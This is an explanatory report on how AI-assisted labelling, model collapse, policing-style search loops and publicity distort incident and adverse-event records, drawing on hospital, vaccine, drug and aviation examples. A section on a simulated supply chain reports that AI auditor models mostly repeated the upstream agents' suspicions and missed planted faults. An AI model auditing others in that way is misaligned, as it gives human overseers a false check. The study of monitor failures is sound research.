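The rule can lower the share of reports blamed on individuals as well as raise it. In a hospital where unaided staff would choose "individual error" for 40% of reports, the same loop at 80% acceptance would push the share down to 9%. Two hospitals that started 20 points apart would end up 82 points apart, and a model trained on both would learn to attribute incidents to careless staff at one and bad systems at the other.

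The loop can also hide a real change. Suppose the first hospital has reached 91%, and then its staff learn to look for causes beyond the individual and would now choose the label for only 40% of reports unaided. The recorded share would fall to 86% and stay there, because the model would keep suggesting the old answer and staff would keep accepting most of its suggestions. Even if the model copied proportions exactly (g(p) = p), with 80% acceptance about half of any change would still be missing from the labels three years later.

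h may differ from the true share, because staff working unaided may blame individuals too often or too rarely. A drift away from their judgement could therefore bring the labels closer to the truth, but only by chance, since nothing in the loop depends on what happened in the events.

### When do models favour the commoner label?

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the problem with pictures of healthcare workers. Suppose nothing in the pictures shows whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and the training data has twice as many nurses as doctors. A model would be most accurate if it always answered "nurse", which is right two thirds of the time, but its labels would then contain no doctors. A model that answered "nurse" for a random two thirds of the pictures and "doctor" for the rest would preserve the proportions, but it would be right only five times in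 nine.

Developers usually want the most likely label for each report, so they choose a model that gives it, perhaps without realising how this affects the totals. The effect should be small when the text makes the label obvious and large when it doesn't.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments fit this. In one, half of the training pictures showed dogs, which are fairly easy to recognise. The researchers started with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds, with the latest model labelling 80% of the additions. The share of pictures that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the same period because it had more data, so developers who tracked only accuracy would have missed the drift.

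The result was much worse on a harder task, in which the model had to describe what people were doing in photographs and who was doing it. For activities such as cooking, in which the data labelled most people as women, the average share labelled as women was 70% in the data but 90% in the first model's labels. (The squaring rule in the illustration above would have given 84%, so it is not an extreme assumption for a model like this.) The share reached 97% after 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. For activities in which the data showed mostly men, the models' labels shifted further towards men.

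Most of the distortion appeared before the loop began. The first model added 20 points and the next 16 rounds added 7, partly because there was little room left for it to grow. A hospital could therefore catch a problem like this early by comparing its first model's proportions with those in its staff's labels.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on the drift. If people label m new items in each round and the model labels k, and the model's slant is never more than δ greater than the slant of its training data, the total slant cannot exceed

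δ × (m + k)/m

When the model produces 80% of new labels, the multiplier is 5, so a slant of 2 points could grow to at most 10. For the photographs, δ was about 20 points, so the limit is 100 points, which excludes no possible result.

Incident labelling probably includes both kinds of task. A narrative about a patient falling out of bed leaves little doubt about the type of event, so event-type labels may behave like the dogs. Causes are far more ambiguous, and models are worse at identifying them. If it is unclear from a report whether a nurse was careless or the ward was short of staff, a model that always gives the likelier answer will give the same one for every similar report.

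The way a language model chooses its words also affects the drift. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, complete sentences and then trained its successors on the results. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in a passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in versions that chose words at random according to their probabilities. In versions that searched for the most probable passage, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the theoretical limit allowed. Extra quotation marks are harmless, but a habit of recommending "remind staff to follow the procedure" could presumably grow in the same way.

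### Model collapse: rare cases go first

The label loop affects the balance between common categories, but rare categories face a further risk, even if the model favours no category. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. The models first lose information about rare cases. Later, their output varies little and bears little resemblance to the original data.

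Sampling alone can remove rare hazards from the record. Suppose one report in 1,000 describes a particular hazard, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new reports. On average, one of them will describe that hazard, but the chance that none do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none do, a model trained only on those reports cannot learn that the hazard exists, and neither can any later model trained in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this process continues for long enough, only one category will remain. The chance that a given category is the one that remains equals its original share, so a hazard that starts at 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

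Losing rare cases is worse for safety than for most other uses of text. A model that writes adverts can lose an unusual phrase without much harm, but the rarest events in an incident database may be the ones that kill people, and low reporting rates may already leave them underrepresented. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites a similar argument that models may lose minority languages and marginalised communities earlier because they are often thinly represented in training data. The same could happen to patients when staff tend not to report harm to them.

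A live incident database differs from this closed loop because new events keep happening. If a rare hazard vanishes from the training data, the next nurse who reports it will put it back, at least in the narrative. But the model may give that report a more familiar label, which would leave the hazard out of any analysis that relies on labels.

The closest evidence comes from medical records. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on 216,307 radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures had fallen to zero in the researchers' sample, while common findings such as pneumonia still appeared.

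Another of their experiments was more like an incident database, because the cases stayed real and only the write-ups came from AI. Each generation of a model saw the same 9,781 chest X-rays, but learned to describe them from its predecessor's reports. At the start, 96% of the reports were unique. After four generations fewer than 1% were. The share of reports that wrongly said there was nothing acute to find, when the X-ray showed a serious condition, rose from 13% to 40%. Real evidence in front of the model did not protect it from bad examples. (The study's results for collapsed lungs conflict. In one passage detection falls from 82% to 30%, and in another the model finds the condition in 95% of images.)

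These experiments are much harsher than ordinary practice because nobody corrected the reports between generations, and in the main experiments no human-written report entered the training data after the first round. When two doctors edited discharge summaries from a similar loop, they had to change 57% of the text from the first generation and 88% from the third and fourth. He and colleagues argue that busy doctors would let bad text through, which is plausible, but the doctors in their own study noticed the problem.

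### Does keeping the original reports solve the problem?

Many early experiments on model collapse threw away the old data in each round. Incident databases usually keep theirs. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what difference this makes by training small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories. When the researchers added the new stories to everything that came before, the models stayed as good or got slightly better. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so in this experiment "real" only means that the stories came first.)

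They also proved a limit for a simple kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replaces the old, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. If the data accumulates, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 10 rounds, the error is 10 times as large with replacement and 1.55 times as large with accumulation. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its mistakes have much less influence.

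This is a strong reply to the fear that AI text will inevitably ruin the record, but it concerns average error, which can stay low while unusual details disappear. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive image models on photographs of faces and kept all the data, later models still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories. Rare hazards in an incident database may disappear in the same way.

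The proof also covers only random errors that average out to zero, and the label loop produces errors that lean one way. In the formula behind the proof, each round's error counts in proportion to 1 divided by the number of the round. Random errors partly cancel, which is why the sum above contains squares. If every round of AI labels instead adds the same slant b, nothing cancels, and the total slant after n rounds is

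b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The systematic slant is about 1.9b after 10 rounds and 4.2b after 100, and it has no upper limit. Keeping the original data greatly slows its growth but doesn't stop it.

The hospital example behaves similarly. Suppose the hospital has ten years of labels from unaided staff, 60% of them "individual error", and trains each year's model on the whole archive instead of only the previous year's labels. With 80% acceptance and the squaring rule, "individual error" still jumps to 67% of new labels in the first year, because the model assigns the more common label more often than it appears in the archive. The share then rises much more slowly, reaching 74% in the tenth year, compared with 91% for the hospital that uses only the previous year's labels. It would also approach 91% eventually, but that would take centuries.

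Later work disagrees about how reassuring this is, partly because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing real and AI data generally leaves some extra error unless the AI share shrinks towards zero. It counts any data that differs systematically from the real data as synthetic, and finds that this extra error is generally greater in larger models when the difference is big. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether the error grows without limit, because an error can stop growing and still be large enough to matter.

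*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under some standard assumptions and with enough samples, keeping all the data can prevent collapse for a common statistical method even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases without those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Model non-collapse* (2025) finds that a steady supply of real samples is enough to avoid collapse entirely when the data consists of distinct categories, as labels do. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) accepts that accumulating data prevents complete collapse. It tries to forecast the chance that a model will lose most of its coverage of a rare group within a given number of training rounds, which is more useful for safety.

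He and colleagues tested mixtures of real and AI-written radiology reports, using GPT-2 again. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On real reports, the original model's perplexity was about 5. After four generations it was 212 with no real reports in the training data, 8.2 when a quarter were real, and 6.2 when three quarters were. Making a quarter of the reports real therefore prevented most of the increase. But although that model could predict normal medical language, the reports it wrote used only 43 different words, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained with no real reports. Adding up to five times as much AI text made perplexity worse, at 347.

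The result most relevant to incident databases is about slant in the human data. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a loop in which fresh real data arrives in every round alongside AI data, and everything stays in the archive. They proved that the models approach the true distribution, but more slowly if the real share is small. If people supply half of the new data, the proof allows for needing four times as many rounds to halve the error. If they supply a fifth, it allows for 32 times as many. (Both figures assume that the model would learn at least as fast from clean data.)

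If the real data comes from a source with a fixed bias, however, the models approach the biased distribution. Fresh hospital reports would keep a model close to what staff report, which includes nearly every fall and hardly any fluid overload. The theorem also assumes that a model gets closer to its source as it trains on more data. A model that always picks the most likely label may not do that, so the guarantee does not cover the slant in the hospital example.

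Keeping human labels in the training data to prevent model collapse therefore works well against random error but only partly against slant. Old human labels slow the slant that a model adds, and new ones can limit it if the model stays close to its training data. Neither corrects the mistakes people made when labelling.

### When the record decides where people look

In the cases discussed so far, the AI has only labelled or rewritten reports, without influencing which ones are filed. Advisory AI can also tell people where to look for problems, and what they find goes into the record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this kind of loop in software that sends police to areas with many recorded crimes.

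In one model of policing, a single officer covers two areas. A bag contains red balls for one area and black balls for the other, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and returns the ball to the bag. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the area the officer didn't visit don't enter the record.

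If the two areas have equal crime rates and the record starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, from nearly all red to nearly all black, when it should be half and half. Early luck decides which split results, and the officer never finds out. If the rates differ slightly, for example 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the record eventually points to the second area all the time. Every crime the officer finds there is real, so checking individual entries would not reveal the problem.

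Residents also report crimes, wherever the police are. Their reports come from both areas every day and move the record towards the true proportions. But the officer adds discoveries only from the area visited, so more are added for the area that is visited more often. The record settles where these two effects balance, which is not at the true proportions.

Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, one of which had 57% of the combined total. If the system counts residents' reports and police discoveries equally, their formula sends about 60% of patrols to that area. The share rises to 78% if discoveries have 90% of the weight, and to 100% if they have all of it. Independent reports are a good defence against this distortion when they make up a large part of the record. However, in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the distortion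 persisted even with many residents' reports.

Hospitals could create the same loop by using advisory AI to choose which patients' records to review for harm. A model trained on past findings would direct reviewers to the wards where earlier reviewers had found the most harm. The count for those wards would rise, and a ward nobody reviewed would look safe. Uneven searching can skew a record even without AI. An editor's search of the local press made Kosovo the AI Incident Database's leading source of political deepfakes. If a model then recommended searching Kosovo again, its next training set would appear to confirm the advice.

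Ensign and colleagues propose giving each discovery less weight the more often police visit the area. In their simulations, this brought patrols close to the true proportions. But they assume residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere, and they warn that the fix may fail otherwise. Incident reports clearly do not meet that condition. Nurses' voluntary reports would skew the record back towards falls, whatever reviewers found in patients' files.

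### Can a second AI catch the first one's mistakes?

A hospital with more AI-written analyses than its staff can check might use another model to review them. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how well this works when something has gone wrong in a chain of companies.

The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to delivery at a shop. An AI agent handled each step and filed a report. In some runs, the researcher planted a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. A different model, acting as auditor, then had to identify the step where the fault entered. Because the researcher had planted the fault, the right answer did not depend on anyone's opinion, which is rare in studies of incident analysis.

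Each agent's report contained observations and, if the agent had raised an alarm, the step it suspected. When GPT-4.1 mini ran the chain and none of its agents had suspected the right step, the auditor identified that step in 4.1% of cases. Guessing at random among the five steps would have scored 20%. The same auditor scored 60.3% on those cases when it read the underlying documents, so it was capable of the task.

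Arslan then deleted the line naming the suspected step and left the rest of each report alone.

| What the agents had suspected (GPT-4.1 mini) | Auditor's accuracy with the suspicion | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong step | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| The right step | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The auditor had mostly been repeating the agents' conclusion. Hiding that conclusion helped a lot when the agents were wrong and did some harm when they were right. By these figures, hiding it helps overall if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. The threshold was similar when the chain ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a second simulation, about software development, hiding a correct conclusion made no clear difference.

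Stronger auditors had the same weakness. In the cases where GPT-4.1 mini's agents were wrong, GPT-5 found the true step 5% of the time, and 28% of the time once the line was deleted. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13.5% to 52.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, and the strongest may do better, but these results give little reason to expect it, because the weaker auditor did better than GPT-5 after the deletion.

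The auditor also repeated false alarms. In runs with no fault where an agent had wrongly raised an alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34% of cases with one set of agents and 63% with the other. It correctly accused nobody in all 7,996 no-fault cases where the agents had stayed silent, but this does not by itself show that it would overlook a fault that everyone else had missed.

These were simulations with short reports and only two kinds of fault, so the percentages will not apply to hospitals or airlines. But an auditor could easily fail in the same way there, because AI-written incident analyses also put the evidence and the conclusion in one document. If a first model writes that a nurse failed to check the dose, a second model that reads this analysis will probably agree. It is more likely to disagree if it starts from the nurse's narrative and the pump's log without seeing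 the first model's answer.

In the label loop, when a reviewer repeats the first model's answer, the suggested label still goes into the record and the next model still trains on it. The only difference is that the report now appears to have passed a second check, which may make staff more willing to accept the label and so raise a.

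## Can an AI safety warning change what people report next?

In the label loop, staff file the same reports every year and only the labels change. A safety warning can also change which reports people file. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more events.

Suppose a hospital's advisory AI warns that an infusion pump sometimes delivers too much painkiller. A nurse who saw this happen last month, but didn't think it worth reporting, now files a report. Another remembers an unusually drowsy patient and blames the pump, though the drowsiness could have had many causes. Reports about the pump rise from 5 a month to 40. When someone runs the model again, it finds this increase, and a manager takes it as confirmation of the warning. The pump may well be dangerous, but reports could have risen just as much if it weren't, because their number depends on how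 readily staff report events as well as how many events occur.

No study appears to have measured whether an AI-written safety warning changes what people report next. The existing evidence concerns warnings about drugs and vaccines from journalists, patients and regulators. People would probably react in much the same way to a warning drafted by an AI, especially if a hospital or regulator published it under its own name.

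### Television news and an antidepressant

In 2017, New Zealand's government drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered complaints about it in February and April 2018, and the country's most-watched television news programme ran four items between September and November. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the reports to the national adverse reactions database.

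| Reports about the new version | Monthly average before any coverage | Monthly average during the television coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 6 | 79 |
| Suicidal thoughts (mentioned on television) | 0.4 | 24 |
| Electric-shock sensations (mentioned) | 0 | 7 |
| Dizziness (not mentioned) | 0.2 | 7 |
| Irritability (not mentioned) | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The newspaper stories had a smaller effect, with an average of about 26 reports a month. People filed a total of 24 reports in August 2018, just before the television items, and the three months after the television period, or 6 a month, the same as before any coverage. Patients had been taking the new tablets since the previous year, so the coverage is by far the most likely reason for the increase.

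It is harder to say what the extra reports describe. MacKrill and colleagues attribute them to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect feel it, or blame the medicine for an ordinary symptom. If worry about the news made some patients ill, then events increased along with reports, but the drug did not cause the additional events. The extra reports could also describe genuine reactions that patients had not bothered to report earlier. MacKrill and colleagues cite an estimate that national databases receive fewer than 10% of adverse reactions. If patients reported 5% of reactions to this drug, six reports a month would mean 114 unreported reactions a month. More than 1,000 would have built up by September 2018, which is more than enough to account for all 317 reports from the months of television coverage.

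The news also began to cover the reports themselves. The second television item, broadcast 24 days after the first, mentioned that more than 200 people had reported reactions. At 6 reports a month, it would have taken almost three years to reach 200, so much of that total had probably followed earlier coverage.

A false alarm can harm people. MacKrill and colleagues cite research linking negative news about statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients stopping the drugs and, in Denmark, to a later rise in heart attacks and cardiac deaths.

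### When publicity helps to find a real problem

An earlier New Zealand case is less clear-cut. From 1973 until October 2007, the national database received 14 reports of suspected adverse reactions to the thyroid medicine thyroxine, according to Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator. Then the formulation of Eltroxin, a brand of thyroxine, changed. The database received 43 reports in the next eight months, and another 251 in about three weeks after newspapers and television covered the complaints in mid-June 2008.

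Medsafe found that many of these patients had not at first suspected their tablets because they had been stable on the same dose for years. Someone reinterpreting an unrelated symptom might give that account, but so might someone with a genuine reaction. Better evidence came from patients whose symptoms improved when they stopped taking the tablets and came back when they started again. bpac, an organisation that advises New Zealand's prescribers, counted these cases in favour of a real effect. A few such cases are more useful for judging cause than hundreds of other reports, but a model that ranks hazards by number of reports would give them no extra weight.

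Too little publicity can hide a problem. When the manufacturer changed Eltroxin's formulation in Israel in 2011, doctors began to see patients with hormonal imbalances but did not connect the symptoms with the tablets, because nobody had told them about the change. The health ministry later instructed the company to alert doctors and patients, according to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*. An earlier warning would probably have produced more reports, and more accurate ones.

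Regulators' warnings can also increase reporting. French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a 2001 warning. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* suggests that such increases may mean health workers have learned to recognise a reaction, not that it has become more common.

Publicity can change the content of reports too. *Spontaneous adverse event notifications by patients* (Viard, Parassol-Girard and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,544 reports from patients in France during a media crisis over Levothyrox, another reformulated thyroid drug. The 1,372 reports about Levothyrox (89%) listed an average of 5.4 symptoms, compared with 3.1 for other drugs, and the symptoms were often unrelated to the disease or the treatment. A model trained on these reports would learn to associate Levothyrox with an unusually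 long list of side effects.

### What VAERS can detect

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has collected US reports of health problems after vaccination since 1990. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it. Anyone can file a report, including patients and parents. Health workers must report certain events, and manufacturers must report every event they learn of. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that the system accepts reports whether or not the vaccine seems a likely cause, and that media attention can raise the number of reports, make real patterns harder to detect and create a false impression of danger.

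VAERS cannot establish cause by itself because it has no comparison group and usually no count of how many people received the vaccine. Suppose 10 million people are vaccinated, and an illness affects 1 person in 100,000 every month, vaccinated or not. About 100 of the 10 million will fall ill in the month after their injection by coincidence. If people report 10% of those cases, VAERS will receive 10 reports. If a warning raises the reporting rate to 60%, it will receive 60, even though the vaccine caused none of the cases. A vaccine that doubled the risk but got no publicity would produce only 20 reports.

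Even so, VAERS has found real hazards. In July 1999, CDC published 15 reports of infants developing a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. The agency said the evidence did not establish a causal link, but recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants and confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. Jake Scott, an infectious disease physician at Stanford, describes these events in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article for CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre. The July announcement could easily have prompted more reports, but the comparison studies did not depend on the number of reports.

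VAERS also flagged rare cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, particularly in young males, and a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Researchers investigated the myocarditis cases extensively, and the results guided clinical recommendations, according to CIDRAP's *The COVID vaccine myocarditis signal was real but is now resolved*. CDC can do this kind of follow-up through the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network in large US health systems that lets it look for problems without waiting for reports.

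### The health department's AI tool

The US health department (HHS), which oversees both agencies, is developing a language-model tool for VAERS. *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an entry in HHS's 2024 list of AI projects, says that the FDA began developing the tool in-house in December 2023 to answer reviewers' queries about the data. HHS's inventory of 2025 uses gave the tool a more ambitious purpose, to find patterns in the reports and generate hypotheses about vaccines' negative effects. HHS had not yet deployed it at that point, according to Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a republished Wired article. HHS does not appear to have published a newer status, so there is no basis for saying that the tool has influenced any reports.

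A tool that helps reviewers find reports is unlikely to prompt new ones, but a tool that generates hypotheses could do so if someone publishes those hypotheses. Suppose it examines 1,000 pairs of a vaccine and an unrelated symptom, and 5% look unusual by chance, producing 50 false hypotheses. Reviewers should be able to discard most of these by checking them against medical records before anything is announced. But if officials announce all 50, people may start reporting those symptoms, and the tool will find more support for each hypothesis the next time it runs. Developers who judged the tool by whether reports later increased would then count its false alarms as successes.

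Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, told Wired that language models might detect unknown safety problems but that he expected "a lot of false alerts". Checking them takes skilled people, and Goodman pointed to deep staff cuts at the CDC.

### Has the FDA replaced VAERS?

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which brings together reports about drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and other products. The FDA's announcement lists VAERS among the "legacy systems to be replaced", but in a note beside that entry the FDA says that it will display VAERS data in AEMS and that it manages VAERS jointly with CDC. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* reported that AEMS replaces VAERS, an understandable confusion given that list.

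VAERS still collects vaccine reports, and AEMS is a new way to view them. The FDA says it moved the data from its old drug database into AEMS, but VAERS keeps its own website, reporting forms and requirements. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) confirms that the launch of AEMS left these unchanged. In October 2026, HHS announced plans to update VAERS and pay doctors for reporting to it, which it would have no reason to do if AEMS had replaced VAERS.

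The FDA says AEMS publishes reports in real time rather than quarterly, as it did before, and Fiscus says the public dashboard refreshes daily. A real cluster of injuries could therefore become visible sooner, but so could the effects of a warning. In New Zealand, the number of reports was on television within a month of the first broadcast. With a daily dashboard, a journalist or an advisory AI could watch that number rise from the next morning, before anyone had investigated any of the reports.

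The dashboard makes users acknowledge that the data cannot establish event rates or show how they change over time. A model given only the downloaded reports might never receive that notice. Fiscus expects more claims of vaccine injury to follow, partly because more people will use the data and partly because AEMS shows much less of the narrative than CDC's search tool. The FDA hopes that openness will encourage people to send more complete reports. If it does, each report will be more useful, but comparisons with earlier years may be less reliable.

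### Officials, critics and people who report injuries

Officials argue that the old systems were slow and missed too much. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said at the launch that they had created "blind spots". *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (Aboulenein, 2026) reports that, under the October plans, a new clinic will study patients who report problems after vaccination, and electronic health records will have to capture such problems. VAERS receives reports of only a fraction of what happens after vaccination, so there is a good case for making it easier to use, and Scott agrees with that part.

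Scott objects that paying doctors will increase recorded injuries even if actual injuries stay the same, which seems right. The payment would apply to suspected vaccine injuries but not to the same illnesses in unvaccinated people, so it would not provide the missing comparison between the two groups. A model trained on reports from before and after the change could misclassify the resulting increase in reports as a new danger.

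Other critics fear that officials will use weak hypotheses to justify decisions they already favour. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office and has removed several vaccines from the list recommended for all children. Wired reports that Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, wrote a memo blaming COVID-19 vaccines for the deaths of at least 10 children, but cited no evidence. FDA staff had already reviewed those deaths, which had been reported to VAERS. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners objected to the stricter rules Prasad proposed. None of this involved the AI tool, but it shows that a senior official can treat VAERS reports as proof of cause without AI.

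People who believe a vaccine injured them complain instead that nobody takes their reports seriously. Kennedy has taken up their cause. CIDRAP's *HHS launches new major vaccine injury intuitive* quotes him as saying, "We must listen to patients and families who report vaccine injuries". Vaccines do injure some people. A federal programme has paid about $5 billion on roughly 12,300 injury and death claims since 1988, according to Aboulenein. Campaigners also say that reports disappear from VAERS. *FDA Unveils New Vaccine Injury Tracking System*, from a newsletter sympathetic to them, cites a 2023 BMJ investigation which found that corrections and updates, including later deaths, went into a private version of the database.

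Since May 2025, CDC and the FDA have published secondary reports about the same patient and dose, which may answer part of that complaint. HHS's *About VAERS* warns that the files now seem to contain more reports, but the added ones describe events already on record. A developer who missed the warning could count the same event twice.

Some patients want a medical code for COVID-19 vaccine injuries, which would make their cases easier to find in health records. Medical authorities have not formally recognised the syndrome these patients describe, which includes symptoms such as fatigue and insomnia. Axios' *Effort to classify COVID vax injuries gains momentum* (2026) reports that, according to Scott, a leaked committee report estimated the frequency of injuries at between 1 in 33,000 people and 1 in 111. Those estimates differ by a factor of about 300. Collecting more VAERS reports would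 not narrow that range much, because nobody would know how many were prompted by publicity. Comparing the patients with similar unvaccinated people could narrow it, and would also be a better response to those who feel ignored.

### From an AI incident database to the news and back

Databases of AI incidents could have a similar loop, with journalists rather than patients doing the reporting. The lead editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID) argued in a roundup of new entries that deepfake fraud had become a standard business model. The Guardian took up that analysis in a February 2026 article on industrialised deepfake fraud, according to Atherton. The article could prompt other journalists to look for such scams, and their stories could become AIID entries, since the database relies mainly on news. An advisory AI that searched the AIID would then find more deepfake fraud, and its warnings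 could give journalists another reason to write about it.

So far this is only a possibility. Scams were the largest category in the AIID's next batch, making up 22 of the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026. But at least seven of those 22 took place in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2023 or 2024, long before the Guardian article. Atherton had been searching the region's press for incidents the database had missed, which explains why those seven were added better than the article does. Nobody appears to have measured whether the article led to any new entries.

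## How can the distortions be measured and reduced?

Many of the distortions in the record come from events that nobody reported. To measure these distortions, researchers need evidence that does not depend on someone choosing to file a report, such as medical records in hospitals or radar and flight recorder data in aviation.

### Searching medical records for unreported harm

When a child's heart stops, an ambulance crew may give adrenaline in a dose based on the child's weight. A misplaced decimal point can make the dose ten times too large. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present SAFE-AI, a system built to find such overdoses in ambulance charts, along with delays of 10 minutes or more in giving the drug. A language model extracts facts such as the child's age, weight and dose, then ordinary code does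 the arithmetic and checks for errors. GPT-4o wrote the code from doctors' rules, and experts can inspect it.

The researchers tested the system on 300 charts. Two specialist doctors had independently reviewed each chart and then settled their disagreements. They found 34 overdoses and 68 delays.

| Method | Overdoses found (of 34) | False alarms | Delays found (of 68) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
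| Language model alone | 32 | 28 | 55 | 18 |
| Language model with the rules but no code | 34 | 21 | 0 | 31 |
| SAFE-AI | 31 | 4 | 60 | 18 |

SAFE-AI was 97.7% accurate on overdoses and 91.3% on delays (the paper's abstract gives 97.9% and 91.6%). A program that never reported an overdose would have scored 88.7%, so the counts in the table are more informative. The code removed most of the false alarms about overdoses, but with it SAFE-AI missed one more case than the language model alone. Some of the remaining disagreements were over contradictory charts or doses at the threshold, where the doctors' answer was also debatable. The doctors took over 10 minutes per chart, and SAFE-AI took less than one.

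This approach needs a precise rule for each kind of error. Guidelines give one for adrenaline doses, but no formula defines when a nurse has noticed a problem too late. The system also does not explain why an overdose happened, and neither it nor the doctors could find doses the crew never wrote down.

Another system searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 serious incidents that nobody had reported to hospital management. The study is one of 15 that De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2026) review in *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse Event Detection*. Most of the 15 tested a system at only one hospital or in a narrow clinical setting.

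Wide searches can produce many false alarms. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a test in cancer care in which a model caught about 95% of harmful events and correctly cleared about 94% of patient encounters without harm, but only about 15% of the encounters it flagged involved real harm. These figures fit a harm rate of about 1%. If 110 of 10,000 encounters involved harm, the model would catch about 105 of them and wrongly flag about 590 others. The review sensibly recommends using such models to decide what people should read first. If a hospital filed every flag as an incident report, most of those reports would describe harm that never happened.

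People can do this checking faster with AI help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026), reviewers looked for skin reactions to cancer treatment in clinical notes. Help from a language model raised their F1 from 0.77 to 0.88 and roughly halved the time they took. Agreement between reviewers (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The higher F1 is better evidence of improvement than the higher agreement, because reviewers who read the same AI suggestion may agree even when it is wrong.

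Medical records are also an imperfect standard for judging how much staff report. In *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, reviewers used one search tool on 100 patients and another on 100 similar patients. They found 1 adverse event with the first tool and 30 with the second. If staff had reported three events in each group, their apparent reporting rate would be 300% with the first tool and 10% with the second. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* found that only about one in seven studies of such tools reports how often their warning signs point to real harm. Anyone who calculates a reporting rate from medical records should therefore name the tool that reviewers used.

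### Close encounters near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342 collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB then examined what the available data had shown before the accident.

According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02*, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, or about 18 a year. Controllers filed other reports, but the Army's near-miss system contained none from the area. Radar data showed many more encounters, though the number depends heavily on how close the aircraft had to be to count as an encounter.

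| Distance between plane and helicopter | Encounters, October 2021 to December 2024 | Average per month | Pilot reports per 100 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 390 | 0.4 |
| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 5.4 | 28 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 2.2 | 68 |

The last column divides the pilots' average of 1.5 reports a month by the radar figures. The result is only a rough guide, because the periods differ and some reports may describe encounters outside these limits. (The 85 pilot reports and the 85 encounters in the bottom row are separate counts that happen to match.) Depending on how a close encounter is defined, pilots reported almost none of them or more than half.

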